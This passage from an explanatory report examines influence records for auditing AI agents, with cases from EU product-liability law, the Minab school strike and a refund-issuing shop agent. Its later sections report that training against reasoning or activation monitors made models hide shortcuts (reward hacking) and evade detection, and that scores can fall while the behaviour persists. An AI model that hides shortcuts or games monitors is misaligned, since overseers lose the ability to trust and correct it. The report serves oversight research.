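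A customer rarely has the logs needed to prove any of this. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a legal commentary, describes this disclosure rule as the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them do.

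The directive also sets out when a court must presume part of the claim:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
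| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may matter most for agents, because it applies even when the defendant has disclosed everything. A customer with the full log might still be unable to establish why a neural network deleted the photos. Courts have yet to decide what counts as "excessively difficult".

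These rules give companies reasons both to keep records and to avoid making them. A log might prove the customer's case, and a company that never logged its agent's contexts has nothing to disclose. The directive doesn't explicitly treat a missing log as withheld evidence. But without a log, the company would struggle to rebut a presumption. With the full context and the same model version, it might be able to show that the agent deletes the photos just as often without the note, because the customer had asked it to empty that folder. If the makers of a high-risk system would still rather keep no log, the AI Act's logging duties will matter more than the directive.

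The time limits for claims are far longer than 30 days of log storage. A customer has three years to bring a claim from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

Influence evidence may be most useful in disputes between the companies. The customer can claim the full amount from the seller without working out which component failed, and the seller can't reduce what it owes by showing that an attacker planted the note. Once it has paid, the seller can try to recover money from the memory vendor or the model developer. It would have to show whose component was defective, and tests with and without the note would help. But a seller can't recover from a small software company if the seller waived that right by contract.

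### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). There is no final count. Several news organisations have cited US officials or sources who attribute the strike to US forces, although the US government has not directly accepted responsibility.

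People approved this strike, but it raises the same questions that arise when an agent acts alone: what information went into the decision, who supplied it and who should have checked it.

Much of the reporting points to outdated intelligence. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, said satellite images showed that a wall had separated them since 2015. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but used a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, because they were in a hurry to provide targets, also bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out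 of date.

The part AI played is disputed. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines data such as satellite images and radar signals, identifies which unit could best strike a target and suggests how to strike it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, and that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

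*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human intelligence work. On this account, the compound was probably already on a target list the US had compiled over decades. O'Connor, writing eight months later, cites reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

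A complete record of inputs could settle some of these questions:

| Question | Could a record of inputs settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did Maven or Claude suggest, rank or summarise this target? | Yes, if it covers their outputs as well |
| How old were the images that reviewers used? | Yes |
| Did the 2019 note reach the people who approved the strike? | Mostly, though someone could have mentioned it in conversation |
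| Did commanders see the warnings? | Partly. A log could show that someone overrode a warning, but not whether they had read it |
| Would the strike have gone ahead with current intelligence? | Partly. Investigators could rerun the software, but not the commanders' decision |
| Did anyone break the law? | No, although the record could be evidence |

If the reports are right, an influence score would miss the two most important pieces of information. The 2019 note had no effect because it never arrived, and the warnings failed to stop the strike because commanders bypassed them. An investigator would find both by asking what should have changed the decision, rather than what led to it.

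AI could also have contributed without selecting the school. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target at that pace. The log for one strike could show how long its review took, but not whether a slower campaign would have caught the mistake. To assess that, investigators would need to compare error rates across many strikes with longer and shorter reviews.

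AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This would rule out a stray missile, but it doesn't show that the people who approved the strike knew the building was a school. The US government rejects the findings.

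Members of Congress say the officer investigating the strike submitted a report in April. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what service members had told the investigation. Some of the questions in the table may therefore already have answers that the victims' families, Congress and the public can't see.

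## Scalable oversight: whether influence records let a supervisor check more

The pace of the strikes on Iran left operators very little time to review each target. Anyone who supervises many AI agents has a similar problem, usually with less at stake. One request to a coding agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a company may run many agents at once, so nobody can read everything they do. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for the supervisor to check in full.

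Influence records mainly help when there is too much work for a supervisor to check. Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and a manager has time to read fifty runs. A record that identifies the two or three inputs behind each action could save the manager a lot of reading. It would help less when the work is too difficult for the supervisor to understand. For example, a list of the results a mathematical proof relies on is little use to someone who can't follow the proof.

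### The argument in four premises

The case for using influence records in oversight depends on four premises:

1. A few inputs decide most actions.
2. A tool that the supervisor has reason to trust can find those inputs.
3. The supervisor judges actions better with those inputs in view.
4. The record stays informative when developers train models against it.

Even if all four hold, reading less per action isn't enough. In a typical A3Bench run, only 4 of the 23 steps before the action are relevant to the audit question. If reading time is proportional to the number of steps, a manager who sees only those 4 could check about 290 actions instead of 50, which is still less than 3% of the week's total. The record would also have to help the manager choose which actions to check, for example by flagging refunds that none of the influential inputs justify.

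### How few inputs decide an action

The largest set of labelled agent runs seems to support the first premise. Chen and colleagues divided 1,351 runs into components, such as a message, a memory or a tool call with its result. Runs averaged 6.6 to 21.7 components, depending on the group, and the longest had 97. Each run has one labelled primary cause. For unsafe actions, the labels also mark chains of components that passed the influence along or helped carry out the action. In every group, fewer than half of the unsafe runs had a chain of either kind, and those chains averaged only about 1.5 components.

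However, the labelling scheme partly guaranteed this result, because it would have given a single primary label even to an action that depended equally on five inputs.

This objection applies less to deletion tests, because they measure dependence directly. ContextCite's results also suggest that few inputs matter, but its experiments used tasks such as answering questions about a text, not choosing actions.

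Qian and colleagues did study agents, and one or two components stood out in each of the four cases they discuss in detail. In one, an agent moved a delivery from the front door to the garage after a user reported a rainstorm. The highest-scoring text was a pair of memory entries recording heavy rain and a high level of risk. The researchers built these cases to test their method, so one would expect a clear driver in each.

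A few inputs may also decide each action without deciding the run as a whole, so a supervisor could find those inputs for every action and still not understand why the run took the course it did. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) measured how deleting random parts of an agent's history affected the rest of its run. Deleting 10% reduced the total input over the run by 61%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. The amount deleted poorly predicted the effect because each deletion could change what the agent did next, and therefore how much it read. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

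### Finding those inputs

The best system on A3Bench named the correct source for 64.5% of questions, but a supervisor often needs more than the source. In the refund case, a full explanation might have four links, leading from the customers' ratings to the memory note, then to the agent's decision, the refund request and finally the payment. If a tool gets each link right 65% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 18% of the time (0.65⁴).

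| Accuracy for each link | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|
| 65% | 18% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

Errors probably aren't independent, because a confusing run can cause several at once. If the errors always occurred together, 65% of chains would be fully right. Liu and colleagues measured how often a method found exactly the right set of steps between the source and the action, which is close to measuring how often the whole chain is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right set for 30.1% of questions, and their own system did for 29.8%. Telling their system how many steps to look for raised its score to 45.8%, which means that many of its errors came from listing too many or too few. These scores don't account for whether the source was right, so the share of fully right chains can't be higher than the scores.

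The best method also depends on the kind of action. Chen and colleagues compared leave-one-out with the temporal gain, which scores each piece of a run as it is added. On runs from AgentDojo, the temporal gain ranked the labelled cause first for 62% of ordinary actions, compared with 37% for leave-one-out. For unsafe actions on the same benchmark, leave-one-out did better, at 60% compared with 35%. A supervisor looking for unsafe actions doesn't know in advance which actions are unsafe, so can't choose the method on that basis.

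Simple rules can do better than either method. On one group of refusals, the temporal gain found the labelled cause only 13% of the time. Always naming the component immediately before the refusal would have found it at least half the time.

Reruns can check a tool's answers, but they can also mislead, because rerunning from an irrelevant step repeats the later decisions that matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a simulated chain of four steps: an irrelevant step, a retrieval, another irrelevant step, and a tool call that usually follows what the retrieval returned. Rerunning from the irrelevant first step changes the average outcome exactly as much as rerunning from the retrieval.

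If the later steps reuse the original random numbers, both irrelevant steps score zero. But the retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten, when its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. A step at which the agent always makes the same choice scores zero too, because asking it to choose again changes nothing. A supervisor who reads zero as "no influence" could therefore dismiss the step that mattered most.

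Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for identifying the responsible step. One, which Shah's replay tool uses, picks the last step at which the outcome could still change, and the other picks the step whose own choice made the most difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs, so a record needs to include which rule was used to produce it.

### How accurate the tool has to be

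Errors matter less if the supervisor uses the tool only to choose what to check. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 actions are unjustified, and a tool flags 65 of them along with 5% of the others, for a total of 560 flags. A manager with time for 290 short checks could check about half of the flagged actions and would find roughly 34 unjustified ones, assuming that a short check always reveals the problem. Checking 290 actions at random would find about three, and reading fifty full runs would on average find fewer than one.

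The same tool would be a poor basis for telling an accountant that the week's refunds were sound, because it did not flag the other 35 unjustified actions.

Computing time also limits the choice of tool. On one high-end graphics processor, Liu and colleagues' system would need roughly 20 hours for 10,000 actions. If the shop instead removed each of 23 steps in turn, with ten reruns for each and ten more with nothing removed, it would need 240 reruns per action, or 2.4 million in total. Removal tests are more practical for a small random sample of actions, which would show how often the faster tool is right about this agent. Without such a check, the supervisor has little reason to trust the faster tool.

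### Whether the inputs help a supervisor judge

There is good evidence that a short list of inputs can help a weaker model detect attacks. Štorek and colleagues gave a judge model with 8 billion parameters the parts of each run that GIF scored highest. The judge matched or outperformed GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting and cost up to 81 times less. If a small model can check actions as well as a large one, a supervisor can afford to check many more of them.

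Attacks are an easy case, however, because an instruction in a CV to recommend the applicant regardless of the criteria looks wrong by itself. But the note that refunds earn top ratings might look harmless to a judge who hasn't read the 14-day rule, and a ranking by influence could leave that rule out. The supervisor should therefore see the rules that apply to an action as well as the inputs that influenced it.

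Some actions are hard to judge from their inputs. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asked model judges how much each of 2,849 actions in 167 runs had contributed to the agent's progress. When a judge could also see an action's immediate result, the action moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. In one run, the agent's task involved heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Before seeing what followed, the judge scored putting the mug away too early at 0.79 and going to the microwave at 0.23. After seeing more of the run, it gave more credit to steps like going to the microwave.

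These scores measured progress, not whether an action was allowed. Whether the shop's agent was allowed to issue a refund doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, so a supervisor checking refunds against a policy often wouldn't need to see the results, though one looking for wasted or risky steps would.

People may also trust an explanation too much. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and didn't make the person and the AI together more accurate.

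An influence record has a different purpose, which is to help the supervisor find faults, but a wrong record could have the same effect. If it listed the tracking result as the source of the refund, the manager might never look for the memory note. A fair trial of influence records would give some reviewers the full log, some a correct record and some a wrong one. It would compare how many bad actions each group caught, how long they took and how confident they were. Without the third group, the trial would miss the harm that a wrong record can do.

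### What training does to a record

A record can be accurate when a supervisor first uses it but become misleading after further training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

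Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned grew from about 11 to about 46.

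In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

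Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not fully protect it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites research in which supervising only a model's outputs also made its reasoning less open, and the change carried over to other tasks. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but that the benchmark used to discover this did not exist when the model was released.

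A record made by outside measurement may stay more reliable under training than a self-report. The model writes its own reasoning, so training can change the reasoning without changing the action. A removal test measures how the action changes when an input is removed. If the shop penalised its agent whenever removing the memory note made a refund less likely, training could lower the penalty by making the agent stop basing refunds on the note, which is what the shop wants.

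The penalty would also fall if the agent learned to issue the refund whether or not the note was present. The influence score would then be zero, and the shop would lose more money than before. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout* makes the general point that a monitored score can fall while the behaviour persists.

Methods that read a model's internal numbers, such as GIF and AT2, have a further weakness because training changes those numbers. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues on training models against monitors of their internal activity. Some models became honest, and others learned to hide the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. The outcome depended on how good the monitor was, how strongly training penalised what the monitor detected, and how closely training kept the model to its earlier version. Nobody has shown that influence scores would do better if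 models were trained against them.

The shop could avoid much of this risk by keeping influence scores out of training and using them only to check the result. It should also count unjustified refunds separately, so that it doesn't mistake a falling score for better behaviour.

### Debate and step-by-step checking

Influence records may be more useful when combined with other aids to oversight, such as debate. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

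In a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models that had read it argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the story, so judges didn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

An influence test could do the same for claims about causes. If one debater argued that the agent issued the refund because the parcel was late, the other could ask for a rerun without the tracking result. The judge would need to know the test's limits, including that a score of zero doesn't rule out an influence. A debater could also point out omissions that no ranking of the agent's inputs would show, such as the agent's failure to check the refund history.

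Process supervision checks each step of the work as well as the result. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to grade every step of a solution to a maths problem and another to grade solutions by their final answers. Each model then chose from many attempts at the same problems. The step grader chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the other grader for 72%.

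A written maths solution usually includes most of what each step relies on, but an agent's step may rely on a tool result from forty steps earlier. A checker who sees only the last few steps would miss it. An influence record could point the checker to that result. As in the BLADE tests on failed runs, the checker must still judge whether the agent used it correctly.

For many actions, a supervisor doesn't need to know about influence. A program that compares each refund with the 14-day rule would reject the refund for the parcel that was 9 days late, whatever led the agent to issue it. The program could check all 10,000 actions in seconds. Where someone can write the rule down, this kind of check takes less computation and is more reliable than any attribution method.

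The parcel that was 16 days late is a harder case. That refund was justified, so a step checker would probably approve it and a debater would have little to attack. Rerunning the agent without the memory note would show that it was acting on ratings, and the shop could fix the problem before another parcel arrived only 9 days late.
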